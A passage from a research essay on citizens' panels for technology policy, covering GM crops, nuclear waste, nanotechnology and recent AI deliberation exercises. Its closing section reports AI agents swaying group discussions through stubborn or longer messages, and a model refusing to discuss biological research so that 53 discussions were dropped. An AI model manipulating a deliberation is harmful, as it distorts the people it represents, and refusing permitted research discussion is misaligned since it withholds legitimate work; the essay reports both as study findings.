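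The South Korean vote on two partly built reactors is the best test available, because there it was the president who wanted to stop construction. The members voted to finish the reactors, so lay panels do not automatically take the more cautious side. But most members also wanted less nuclear power in future, as Dryzek and colleagues would have expected. The vote fits the explanation about cost better, since stopping would have had an obvious cost. However, this is one case about a different technology, so it cannot settle the matter.

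To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the same questions of officials, of panel members before and after they deliberate, and of people who never attend. They could also convene a panel on something that regulators forbid and many people want, such as a drug that has not finished its trials. If the panel were still more cautious than the officials, the structural explanation would not easily account for this, because the officials would have no growth to defend.

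### Information without discussion

In December 2006, Dan Kahan and his colleagues ran an experiment on nanotechnology that tested the effect of a briefing on its own. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes the design, and *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Nature Nanotechnology, 2009) reports the results.

In an online survey of about 1,850 Americans, roughly 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks, in random order. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). Because the researchers compared separate groups, nobody could change an answer just to seem open-minded, which can happen when people answer the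 same question before and after reading.

Earlier polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology liked it, and some researchers had concluded that the public would warm to it as it learned more. Among those who read only the definition, 81 percent of people already familiar with nanotechnology saw greater benefits than risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. Kahan and his colleagues expected people to divide according to their general outlook on society, so they measured this too. Individualists dislike restrictions on markets and private choice, while communitarians favour collective responsibility. Hierarchs respect established authority, while egalitarians distrust institutions that create inequality.

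| Group | Definition only | With balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Information hardly changed the average answer, but it divided people with different outlooks. They gave much the same answers without it, but after reading the same two paragraphs, hierarchical individualists saw more benefit and egalitarian communitarians saw more risk. People who had known little about nanotechnology did not become more favourable overall.

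The researchers also found a likely reason why people familiar with nanotechnology were so positive about it. These people worried less about many other things too, including mad cow disease, guns and pornography. Reading about nanotechnology can't explain that. People with an individualistic outlook were probably both less worried about such risks and more inclined to read about new technology.

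The effect was small. The gap between the two groups in the table shifted by 0.32 on a scale from 1 to 4, and each group probably had only about 90 informed people. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. Participants did not talk to anyone or question an expert, so the experiment cannot show whether several days of both would have widened or narrowed the gap.

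The experiment does suggest another reason why worry grew at the 2008 forum on human enhancement, where few members were Republicans. Liberals who read the information saw more risk than liberals who did not, while conservatives who read it saw slightly more benefit. A group with few conservatives could therefore have become more worried just from reading its briefing. The group's makeup probably explains only a little of the change, because the difference among Democrats was tiny (2.66 against 2.62) and the forum's shift was large. But the result means that a panel's average can depend on who is in it even when the briefing is fair.

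### Discussion among people who agree

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested the effect of discussion rather than information. They brought together 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado. In small groups made up only of people from their own city, participants discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and an international treaty on global warming. Sunstein explains in an article for Oxford University Press that they gave their opinions anonymously before deliberating.

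On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. The two cities ended further apart, and opinions within each group became more alike. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, add that the same changes appeared even in the opinions people gave anonymously afterwards. The members were therefore not just agreeing in public to avoid conflict.

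This is the group polarization that Sunstein had warned about, in real voters discussing real political questions. News could not have caused it, since opinions changed over the course of a meeting. But unlike a lay panel, the experiment had no expert witnesses or balanced briefing, deliberately grouped like-minded people together, and used issues on which Americans already had firm political loyalties. The forum on human enhancement differed from the experiment in all these ways, and Cobb's small groups showed little sign of polarization.

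### Moderated groups with different opinions

Experiments on ordinary political questions give better evidence of how much the format matters. In September 2019 James Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 registered American voters in Texas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. The voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy in mixed groups with trained moderators, while a control group answered the same questions without attending. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on the proposals that had divided the parties most, and they felt less hostile to each other. Discussion therefore does not always produce the Colorado result.

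Fishkin has an interest in his method's success, though the control group makes his result more reliable than a before-and-after survey alone. But the comparison covers the whole weekend, so it cannot show whether the mixture of opinions, the moderators or the briefing produced the result.

In a 2012 Finnish experiment, the political scientists Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä recruited about 200 people with known views on immigration and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. Every group had a moderator, background information and rules about listening and giving reasons. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and those that began hostile to immigration became more tolerant. This suggests that moderators and rules can prevent polarization even when everyone starts on the same side. Participants might also have wanted to appear tolerant in front of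 researchers, a pressure that would have been weaker on a less sensitive subject.

An earlier deliberative poll, held in New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002, isolated the effect of discussion. Participants discussed whether to expand a local airport and whether neighbouring towns should share tax revenue. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. Researchers surveyed them between the two sessions, when everyone had received the same invitation and briefing but each half had discussed only one topic, so the difference between the halves showed the effect of discussion. Discussion changed opinions only slightly on the airport, a long-running local quarrel, and much more on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about.

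Opinions about nanotechnology in 2008 probably resembled those on revenue sharing. Frontier AI may involve both kinds of question. Many people already have a view on whether AI is dangerous, but few have considered whether a developer should publish a model's weights. A panel might change its mind a good deal about publishing weights and hardly at all about whether AI is dangerous.

None of these three experiments concerned a small chance of an enormous loss, and opinions that move closer together are not necessarily more accurate. But the experiments do support matching a panel to the population by initial opinion as well as by age and sex, because matching by age and sex alone does not guarantee a mixture of opinions. The Korean committee did this, and organisers of a panel on frontier AI could do the same by asking people, before drawing the final list, whether they want developers to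 speed up, slow down or carry on as they are.

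## What governments did with the panels' advice

A panel's advice changes policy only if somebody with power acts on it. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, studied whether this happened in Denmark, where panels had an unusually close link to lawmakers. He surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth and reported a poll on whether the public knew about the conferences. He concluded that panels should help parliament assess technology without replacing it, and that they are more likely to be effective in countries with a strong and articulate civil society. Politicians' accounts are good evidence that they noticed a panel, but weaker evidence that it changed their votes.

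Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, report that Danish conferences in the late 1980s influenced several decisions. Parliament limited genetic screening in hiring and insurance, left genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, and banned food irradiation for everything except dry spices. Goodin and Dryzek concede that sceptics might expect parliament to have done the same anyway. Their article lists eight ways in which a panel can matter:

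| Way of mattering | Example |
|---|---|
| Making policy: the panel's proposal goes forward automatically | In 2004, 160 citizens of British Columbia proposed a new voting system, which the province had promised to put to a referendum |
| Shaping policy: officials or lawmakers choose to use the advice | After deliberative polls for eight Texas electricity companies in 1996–98, the companies invested more in renewable energy |
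| Informing debate: more people hear about the issue | The 1999 Australian conference on GM food attracted wide press coverage, and politicians later cited it in parliament |
| Testing the market: sponsors learn whether the public will accept a plan | Two large meetings in New York rejected all six plans for rebuilding the World Trade Center site, and the planners set them aside |
| Legitimating: a decision becomes easier to accept | A jury in Leicester chose which hospital should specialise in planned care, after 150,000 people had signed a petition against the health authority's choice |
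| Building confidence: people become readier to act | After community meetings in South Carolina, a school district sued local authorities over a developer's tax exemption |
| Overseeing officials: citizens check how they perform | Residents of Chicago question police officers at regular local meetings |
| Resisting co-option: the panel escapes its sponsor's control | Critics expected a Canadian panel on logging to excuse existing practice, but First Nations members strongly influenced its advice |

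Some of these examples provide little evidence about lay panels, because anyone could attend the Chicago meetings and the Canadian logging panel consisted of scientists and representatives of indigenous peoples. Goodin and Dryzek also deliberately chose successes, to answer people who doubted that panels had any effect, and did not test why some advice matters and some does not. Even their successes had limits. In British Columbia, almost 58 percent voted for the new system, short of the required 60 percent, and New York's planners later returned to more commercial designs. Michels and Binnema (2015) report that evidence on policy effects is scarce and that the effects it shows appear to be small.

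### Britain's decision on GM crops

When the report of the GM Nation? debate came out in September 2003, Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, promised to reflect on it and publish a response, according to FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*. On 9 March 2004 she announced that Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape that the government had tested in large field trials, and would approve the GM maize under conditions (Hansard, 2004).

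The trials explain this pattern better than the debate does. The debate found little support for growing any GM crop soon, so a government that followed it would have held back the maize too. The government's scientific advisers had warned in January that growing beet and rape the way they were grown in the trials would harm farmland plants, as Times Higher Education's *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial* (2004) reports, while the maize had passed. The Independent wrote that Beckett had based the decision squarely on the trials.

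In Parliament, the Conservative John Whittingdale quoted a leaked Cabinet minute predicting that the public was "unlikely to be receptive". He asked what the public debate had been for if the government could ignore the 90 percent who opposed GM crops. His figure resembled the results from the debate's open forms, which greatly overstated outright opposition. Beckett answered that the commission that proposed the debate had meant it as a way to explore the range of public concerns, never as a referendum. In a later parliamentary debate, the minister Elliot Morley insisted that the public response "has shaped our response" (Hansard 2004).

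Some measures were consistent with that claim. Farmers who grew GM crops would have to follow a legally backed code to limit mixing with other crops, and the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for neighbours who lost money. The government would also advise farmers who wanted to set up voluntary GM-free zones. But the code came from an advisory commission's proposals, so it is hard to establish how much the debate contributed. Goodin and Dryzek make a stronger case for the debate's influence, arguing that ministers had wanted to move policy in favour of GM crops and failed.

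Three weeks later Bayer CropScience abandoned the approved maize. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) quotes the company's complaint that the conditions were still unspecified, and that further delay would make a five-year-old variety unviable. No farmer in Britain grew a GM crop commercially in the next two decades. The debate may have contributed to this outcome by making ministers more cautious about conditions. But the maize had a poor market anyway, because British supermarkets had been removing GM ingredients from their own products since 1999, and the government's economic study had found only small benefits for farmers.

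### South Australia's waste plan

In November 2016 the South Australian jury voted against taking foreign nuclear waste. The premier, Jay Weatherill, told World Nuclear News that he would weigh its report against the other data from the consultation before responding formally. The head of the state's main business association said that jurors had had too little time and had "defaulted to fear". Within days the opposition Liberal Party came out against the plan. Weatherill then proposed a referendum, with a veto for the Aboriginal community at any chosen site, but only if the main parties agreed to hold one. They did not, and in June 2017 he declared the plan dead.

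The jury could not stop the plan, and Weatherill's referendum proposal shows that he did not regard its vote as final. But the vote denied him the public support he had hoped to show, just when the opposition was deciding its position. The opposition had its own reasons to oppose the project, because a state election was due in March 2018 and many voters and Aboriginal organisations disliked the plan. A project that would run for generations needed the support of both main parties, so the Liberals' decision might have ended it even if the jury had voted yes. The jury's clearest effect was to show the state how strong the resistance was before it had signed any contracts, an effect Goodin and Dryzek call market testing.

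### Britain's search for a waste site

The British government accepted CoRWM's main recommendations on radioactive waste in October 2006, three months after receiving them. This was easier because ministers had no policy of their own to defend and many specialists already preferred deep disposal. The committee's citizens' panels also preferred it, but the weights they assigned had made little difference to the ranking of options. Their advice therefore probably did more to reassure ministers than to change the choice.

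CoRWM had also recommended seeking communities that would volunteer to host the repository. In 2008 the government invited communities to come forward, and Cumbria County Council and two of the county's districts entered talks. In January 2013 both districts voted to continue but the county voted to stop, which ended the process because the government required agreement at both levels. The government began a new search in 2018. By mid-2025, after areas elsewhere had dropped out, the only two areas still taking part were in Cumbria. Scotland, where CoRWM had held one of its panels, chose storage near the surface instead.

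A national panel can therefore help a government choose a method without helping it find a site. The panels' members could not consent on behalf of the people who would live beside the future site. From 2008, ministers also used the advice to argue for new nuclear power stations. Their case relied on the planned repository, although CoRWM had said that its recommendations covered existing waste and that creating more raised different ethical questions.

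### The American nanotechnology forum

The organisers of the 2008 forum on human enhancement told recruits that it would produce recommendations for policy-makers, but according to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, it had no formal link to any decision. In March 2009 the researchers briefed the group of members of Congress interested in nanotechnology and handed out summaries of the recommendations. Members of the Colorado panel also wrote an open letter urging their representatives to listen, but members of Congress did not have to respond to the briefing or the letter.

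Congress would have had little to act on even if it had paid attention, because most of the enhancements did not exist and no agency had a decision pending about them. The disclosure rules that Canada and California announced in 2009 covered materials already in use, a subject the forum's moderators had ruled off topic. The forum mainly affected its own members, who came away more confident in their ability to deliberate but less hopeful of influencing government.

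### The other panels

| Panel | What followed | Other forces |
|---|---|---|
| France 1998, GM crops | In July the government announced a two-year moratorium on GM rapeseed and beet, and kept its approval of maize | It had taken a similar line in November 1997; in September a court suspended the maize approval after Greenpeace sued |
| Australia 1999, GM food | A national gene technology regulator opened in 2001, and compulsory labels for most GM food followed that December | Ministers had agreed in principle to wider labelling before the panel met |
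| NASA 2014, asteroid mission | In 2015 NASA chose to collect a boulder, as participants had preferred | NASA's planetary defence officer already thought it the more logical option; NASA cancelled the mission in 2017 |
| Britain 2011, test of geoengineering equipment | The scientists cancelled it in 2012, although participants had been willing to allow it | A dispute over a patent application and a lack of rules for such research |
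| Japan 2012, nuclear power | In September ministers announced a goal of no nuclear power in the 2030s, which the cabinet did not fully adopt | Mass protests pushed for the goal and business groups against it; a new government dropped it after the December election |
| France 2014, waste repository | The waste agency Andra added a pilot phase before full operation, and a 2016 law required one | The wider public debate had raised similar concerns |
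| South Korea 2017, two reactors | Construction resumed within days | The president had promised to follow the result; a later president abandoned his wider plan to phase out nuclear power |

In most of these cases, the government did something it had already considered or started. The clearest exception is South Korea, where the president gave up his own preference. In Japan, the new goal lasted only until voters changed the government.

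Dryzek and Tucker's *Deliberative innovation to different effect* compares consensus conferences on GM food in Denmark, France and the United States, and traces some of the variation to political systems. Danish institutions used panels to bring citizens into ordinary policy-making, while French officials used them to manage a dispute. In the United States, organisers outside government ran the panels, which worked more as a form of advocacy. If so, a country that copies the Danish procedure will not necessarily get the Danish link to parliament.

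### Denmark gives up its Board

That link did not last even in Denmark. On 15 November 2011 all the parties in parliament agreed to increase the national research reserve by 300 million kroner, to 986 million. They found part of the money by ending the Danish Board of Technology's grant, which had been 10.5 million kroner that year, about 3.5 percent of the increase. The bill that followed, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), presents the closure as a transfer of money to research and does not criticise the Board's panels.

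Three days after the deal, the heads of Europe's other parliamentary technology assessment offices sent the Danish parliament an open letter crediting the Board with a leading role in their field (EPTA, 2011). Parliament still abolished the Board, and a private foundation took over its work on 20 June 2012. The foundation expected an income of about 9 million kroner a year from clients such as local authorities, government agencies and the European Commission.

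EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a 2013 profile, says Danish politicians valued the Board's work highly. It attributes the closure to a decade of increasingly divided politics, in which the left and right blocs talked to each other less and had less use for independent assessments. Requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen sharply over the previous five years. This may be true, but it does not explain why both blocs agreed on the closure. A simpler explanation is that few politicians would defend a small grant when research needed the money. The foundation has to find a paying client for each subject, which makes it harder to hold a panel that no authority wants. It planned rules to keep its projects independent of the people who paid for them.

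### Do panels make decisions legitimate?

Dryzek and colleagues argue that if panels on GM food were nearly always more cautious than governments and had little effect on policy, it is unclear why governments sponsored them, or how the panels could make the resulting policies legitimate. A government that asks for advice and ignores it may look worse than one that never asked. Goodin and Dryzek add that campaigners who see officials disregard a panel may feel justified in breaking the law.

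Sponsors can benefit from a panel even when they reject its advice. The Loop's *Why elected elites might reach for democratic innovations* suggests that panels let politicians test opinion, find cover for unpopular choices and escape deadlock. The Leicester health authority, for example, had spent four years planning its hospitals and met strong protest. One of its administrators said they "would not have got through" without the jury, though the authority had to accept a different hospital from the one it had chosen.

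But this reply explains why politicians hold panels without showing that the panels make decisions legitimate. A politician who wants political cover will prefer a panel that is likely to agree with them. Giving panels more power might not solve the problem. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics*, a study of a permanent citizens' council in German-speaking Belgium, warns that as panels gain influence, they become more attractive targets for the wealthy and powerful.

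Some philosophers question whether legitimacy requires panels. Many theories hold that a policy is legitimate if everyone it affects could reasonably accept it. If "reasonably" refers to what people would accept if they were rational and fully informed, a panel helps mainly by educating its members, and many supporters of panels deny that this is the purpose. John Rawls thought that the most basic laws must rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens share. On that view, the objection that GM food is unnatural cannot justify a law, whether a panel or a minister raises it. Other theories hold that fair procedures make a policy legitimate, and elections and parliaments already provide those. Few people think a tax law is illegitimate because no consensus conference discussed it. These philosophers accept that a panel could correct a debate that had excluded some views, but they think opponents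 of GM food had ample opportunity to speak.

The best reply to that last point is in *Listened to, but not heard!*, which examined Danish parliamentary debates on GM food in 2002 and 2015. It found that members did not consider some of the public's central concerns, particularly that such food was unnatural. People can have every opportunity to speak in newspapers and still get no answer from those who make the decision. Even if parliament was right not to base a law on unnaturalness, as a follower of Rawls could argue, members could still have discussed the objection and explained why they set it aside.

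The argument from shared reasons is also weak against much of what the panels on GM crops wrote, because people of any religion or none can weigh concerns about liability for future harm, monopoly and honest labelling. The philosophers have a good case that a government can decide legitimately without a panel. They deliberately do not address whether panels improve decisions, for example by noticing that an economic model omits the cost of an accident.

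### What went with uptake

The cases suggest four conditions that make advice more likely to matter. There are too few cases to test the conditions separately, and governments that promise to listen may already have been willing to change.

The most visible factor is whether a decision-maker promised in advance to respond, and what they promised matters. British Columbia promised a referendum and held one, and South Korea's president promised to follow the result and did. French law obliged Andra to publish its reply to the public debate. Beckett had promised only to consider the GM report and answer it, which she could do while approving the maize. No one had promised the American forum anything.

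For a panel to influence a decision, the decision also has to be open. In New South Wales, the state premier reportedly assured the drinks industry that he would not legislate on bottle deposits, whatever a citizens' jury recommended. The French government had already approved growing GM maize when its panel met. In Leicester, by contrast, the health authority was stuck and needed a way forward.

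A panel is best held after the important evidence is available and before officials commit themselves. Members of the Danish parliament could ask the Board for a conference several months before they had to take up an issue. GM Nation? ended in July 2003, three months before the government published the trial results that largely decided the matter, so its participants could not discuss them. A panel can also report too early to affect anything, as the American forum did, or when few people are paying attention. The French conference of June 1998 coincided with the football World Cup, which France hosted.

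A panel's answer carries more weight if the question allowed it to say no. The South Australian question included the words "if any", and the Korean panel could vote to abandon the reactors, so politicians on both sides had to take the result seriously. CoRWM's panels had no such option, and the government still took the committee's advice. But when a panel cannot say no, its agreement cannot show that its members wanted the project.

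## Panels that have deliberated on AI

Companies held the first large public exercises on AI in 2023, and universities and governments have since held their own. Most of these exercises considered everyday questions, such as how a chatbot should talk or whether an algorithm may screen job applicants. They therefore provide less evidence than their number suggests about whether lay panels could judge a model that might help someone build a weapon.

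### What the companies asked in 2023

In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to experiment with public input on how AI systems should behave. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these experiments, which asked Americans what rules an AI assistant should follow when users want medical advice, information about vaccines or accounts of wars. Participants wrote and rated statements online, the language model GPT-4 turned the points of agreement into draft rules, and experts and members of the public revised the draft before a final vote. At least three-quarters of participants supported each set of rules. The process took two weeks and cost about $10,000.

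This method is far quicker and cheaper than a consensus conference, but participants did not spend days questioning experts. It also favours "bridging" statements, which win support from people who usually disagree. It suits rules about medical advice, on which most people can agree. If the public is split on whether to slow AI development, the method will tend to leave that question out.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. In 2024 it added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the principles it used to train Claude 3. OpenAI made comparable changes in 2025, after asking about 1,000 people for their views on the document that sets out how its models should behave. In both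 cases the public had a small effect on a product.

Meta's exercise had the strongest design. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it as a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues published the results in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). Most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know what they are talking to. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which re-analysed the data, explains that the organisers randomly assigned people either to deliberate or to a control group, which hardly any earlier panel on a risky technology had done. But the transcripts do not match the survey questions closely, so researchers cannot trace a change of opinion to the arguments people heard.

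Meta has kept using the format. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports on two later forums about privacy and AI-powered wearable devices, one with 300 people in the United States and one with 250 in India.

Participants in all these exercises were asked how a product should behave, but never whether the company should build or release it. They could improve the product but could not refuse it, whereas the South Australian jurors refused nuclear waste.

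### The Colorado poll

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the lab's October 2025 poll, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The act regulated algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, but not generative systems such as chatbots. The lab also surveyed control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans.

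The Colorado groups are small, with 52 participants and 67 non-participants, so chance could explain a difference of less than about 18 percentage points between their final answers. For the national groups, the margin is about 9 points. Surveying the same people beforehand narrows both margins somewhat.

Participants discussed consumers' rights, the legal duties of the companies that build or use the algorithms, and AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing. Harms in these areas fall on one person at a time and happen often enough for regulators to count them. Catastrophic risk was not among the topics, and there was little reason to include it because the act did not address it.

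Some of the rules that the poll's participants had studied were gone within a year. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that a new bill replaced the duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" with a statement that existing discrimination laws apply. Companies that use the algorithms no longer have to complete a lengthy impact assessment.

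According to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, the lab gathered 503 people from the United States and India the following month to consider AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Agents raise concerns closer to those about frontier AI, because they can do damage without a person approving each step. But a forum on how companies should deploy agents for their customers is still mainly about products.

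### Forty citizens in Lausanne

The best documented recent panel met in French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva, and the Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each stage. The federal statistics office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 offered to take part, and the organisers chose 40 in a lottery weighted to match the population on traits such as age, sex, education and political position.

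The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first weekend, members heard two presentations from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI centre, and questioned experts and two members of parliament. They identified eight groups of issues and voted on them. On the second weekend, they reduced these to five, drafted 20 proposals, and edited the final wording together.

The proposals include a federal AI office, a label that guarantees human authorship, stronger copyright, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent body to audit good practice and a task force on cybercrime. Almost all of them concern everyday harms. In their preamble, members also wrote that they wanted to limit the power of AI systems to make decisions by themselves, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", but they did not turn this worry about control into a proposed rule.

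The questionnaire suggests that people in the region did care about the larger risk. Of those who answered, 63 percent were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Asked to choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, roughly 40 percent chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, so these figures may not hold for the whole population, but the assembly's members came from those who replied.

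The briefing may explain why so little of this concern reached the proposals. The published programme lists the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, open models, Swiss projects, digital sovereignty, data security and regulation, but no session on loss of control or biological weapons. The task may also have contributed, because members had to write proposals that Swiss politicians or society could carry out, and the companies that train the most capable models are based elsewhere. Members agreed to keep their group discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they discussed loss of control and set it aside or never discussed it.

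In one proposal, members ask the state for lasting funds for AI research and name EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build, among the examples. EPFL, which organised the panel and gave the main briefings, could therefore receive public money under the recommendations. This does not necessarily mean that it steered anyone. Before any briefing, 57 percent of those surveyed trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. In a closing questionnaire, members scored EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could only judge the topics that the briefings included.

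Members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, and the change was statistically significant. Members of the American forum on human enhancement had instead become more worried. Neither exercise had a control group, although the 137 Swiss volunteers who did not get a place could have served as one.

### Exercises open to anyone

In May 2026 California opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident for a discussion of AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes that drew the most support in the resulting report: holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested that companies test models for bias before releasing them,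 and another wanted to force companies to "open up their black box".

The demand for accountability resembles what lay panels on GM food said about liability. The suggestion to test systems before release was about bias, but it is close to the decisions that frontier developers face. However, as in Britain's GM Nation? debate, people chose whether to join, so the strength of support for a theme does not show how many Californians share it. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) survey of the state found broad concern about AI, most of all about privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity.

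A few smaller exercises dealt with AI risk directly, though none recruited participants by lottery. Project Save the World, a group that campaigns on global threats, asked its own members to study and discuss AI for five weeks from late October 2025, according to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The recommendations they agreed on, published as *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026), open with the water and electricity that data centres use. People who had volunteered to study AI risk thus began with a harm that is already visible, though the order may mean nothing.

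*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard University event on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. It asked how likely they thought this was and how high a priority it should be, and compared their answers with those of AI researchers and the general public. Asking for a probability is useful because written reports seldom contain one. But people who go to a talk on existential risk have usually thought about it already, and one evening of arguments is much less than a panel hears.

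In September 2026, eleven days after the head of Anthropic called for slower progress at the frontier, Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026).

### How lay and expert priorities compare

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the closest expert counterpart to these exercises. In late 2025, 272 specialists judged 24 risks using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, they gave anonymous ratings and reasons, read what the others had written and could revise their answers. This is also deliberation, but the participants don't meet, so status and eloquence count for less.

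For each risk, experts estimated how likely it was to cause harm of various sizes within five years, assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were. The table sets the Swiss answers beside the nearest expert category:

| Concern | Swiss residents very or extremely concerned | Experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious use | 81% | Top five; 21% chance of catastrophe |
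| Deepfakes and false information | 77% | Top five |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Not in the top five |
| AI too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | Dangerous capabilities in the top five; 21.5% chance of catastrophe |
| Job losses | 59% | Not in the top five |
| Biased decisions | 50% | Not in the top five |
| A race between developers | Not asked | Top five; 17% chance of catastrophe |
| Concentration of power | Not asked | Top five; 18% chance of catastrophe |

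The two groups agreed more than the contrast between everyday and catastrophic harm would suggest. Both put malicious use and false information near the top and rated bias and job losses lower. They differed most over the race between developers and the concentration of power, which the Swiss questionnaire did not offer as concerns. Panels on GM crops raised similar questions about who controls a technology without prompting, and a panel on frontier AI might well do the same.

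The answers measure different things, though. Someone who is extremely worried about hacking may be thinking of a stolen bank password, while the expert category includes attacks with biological and nuclear weapons. The study also defines "catastrophe" broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina would have met this definition because it cost about $125 billion, so a 21 percent chance of catastrophe is very different from a 21 percent chance of mass death. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have imagined different kinds of harm, and that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

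With that definition, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions, they put only five above 10 percent, but still put all 24 above 5 percent. A panel given these estimates would be in much the same position as the people at the asteroid forums, who handled chances of 10 to 75 percent fairly well. A panel asked about extinction would face smaller and more disputed numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent.

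Experts also assigned the most responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators, and judged users and the public to be the most exposed. When the Swiss were asked who should bear primary responsibility for governing AI, 31 percent named their own government, only 6 percent named technology companies and 27 percent did not know. The low figure for companies probably reflects distrust more than a wish to excuse them.

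### AI as a helper in discussions

Panels are expensive, and researchers have begun using AI to run them for more people. The most limited use is to help people talk to each other. Stanford's online platform moderates small groups automatically, and a system called the Habermas Machine writes statements that a divided group might accept. In a large British study, participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

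Such help can also change when people make up their minds. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) had some people reflect with an AI before a group discussion, others complete a static version of the exercise, and others do neither. Total opinion change was almost the same in all three groups, averaging 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points, but people who used the AI made more of that change before the discussion. The effect was small, and the AI may have either helped them weigh the arguments or steered them.

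Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should support human deliberation, never replace it. They point out that language models lean towards Western cultural values, tend to flatter users, and under-represent minority views in summaries. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern such tools.

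### Agents that stand in for people

A more ambitious idea is to let an AI agent take part on someone's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on questions of AI safety in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). An agent interviews a person about the topic, then joins a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round under an alias, and another AI, the policy writer, redrafts the group's policy during the discussion. The researchers hope that agents could handle technical topics that would take people weeks to learn, and confidential information that companies could not show to the public.

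They began with invented people, whose life stories a language model had written. In 1,000 discussions about swarms of AI agents, the agents produced sensible ideas, such as requiring human approval for high-stakes actions. But they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers therefore switched to a task with built-in conflict, dividing a budget among four priorities. They measured how close the group's budget came to what each person wanted:

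similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If a person wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group chose 25 for each, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity would be 80.

Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their wishes in numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 moved the group further towards the wishes of the person it represented than four rival models did. A talkative or stubborn member can sway a human panel too, but a facilitator can see that happening. With agents, anyone who learned which instructions work could use them, and 80 percent of the people in the later experiment were at least moderately worried about such manipulation.

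The researchers had to drop another 53 discussions because a model refused to talk about biological research. Developers have good reason to train models to be careful with this subject, but as a result agents may be least able to stand in for people on one of the gravest risks from frontier AI.

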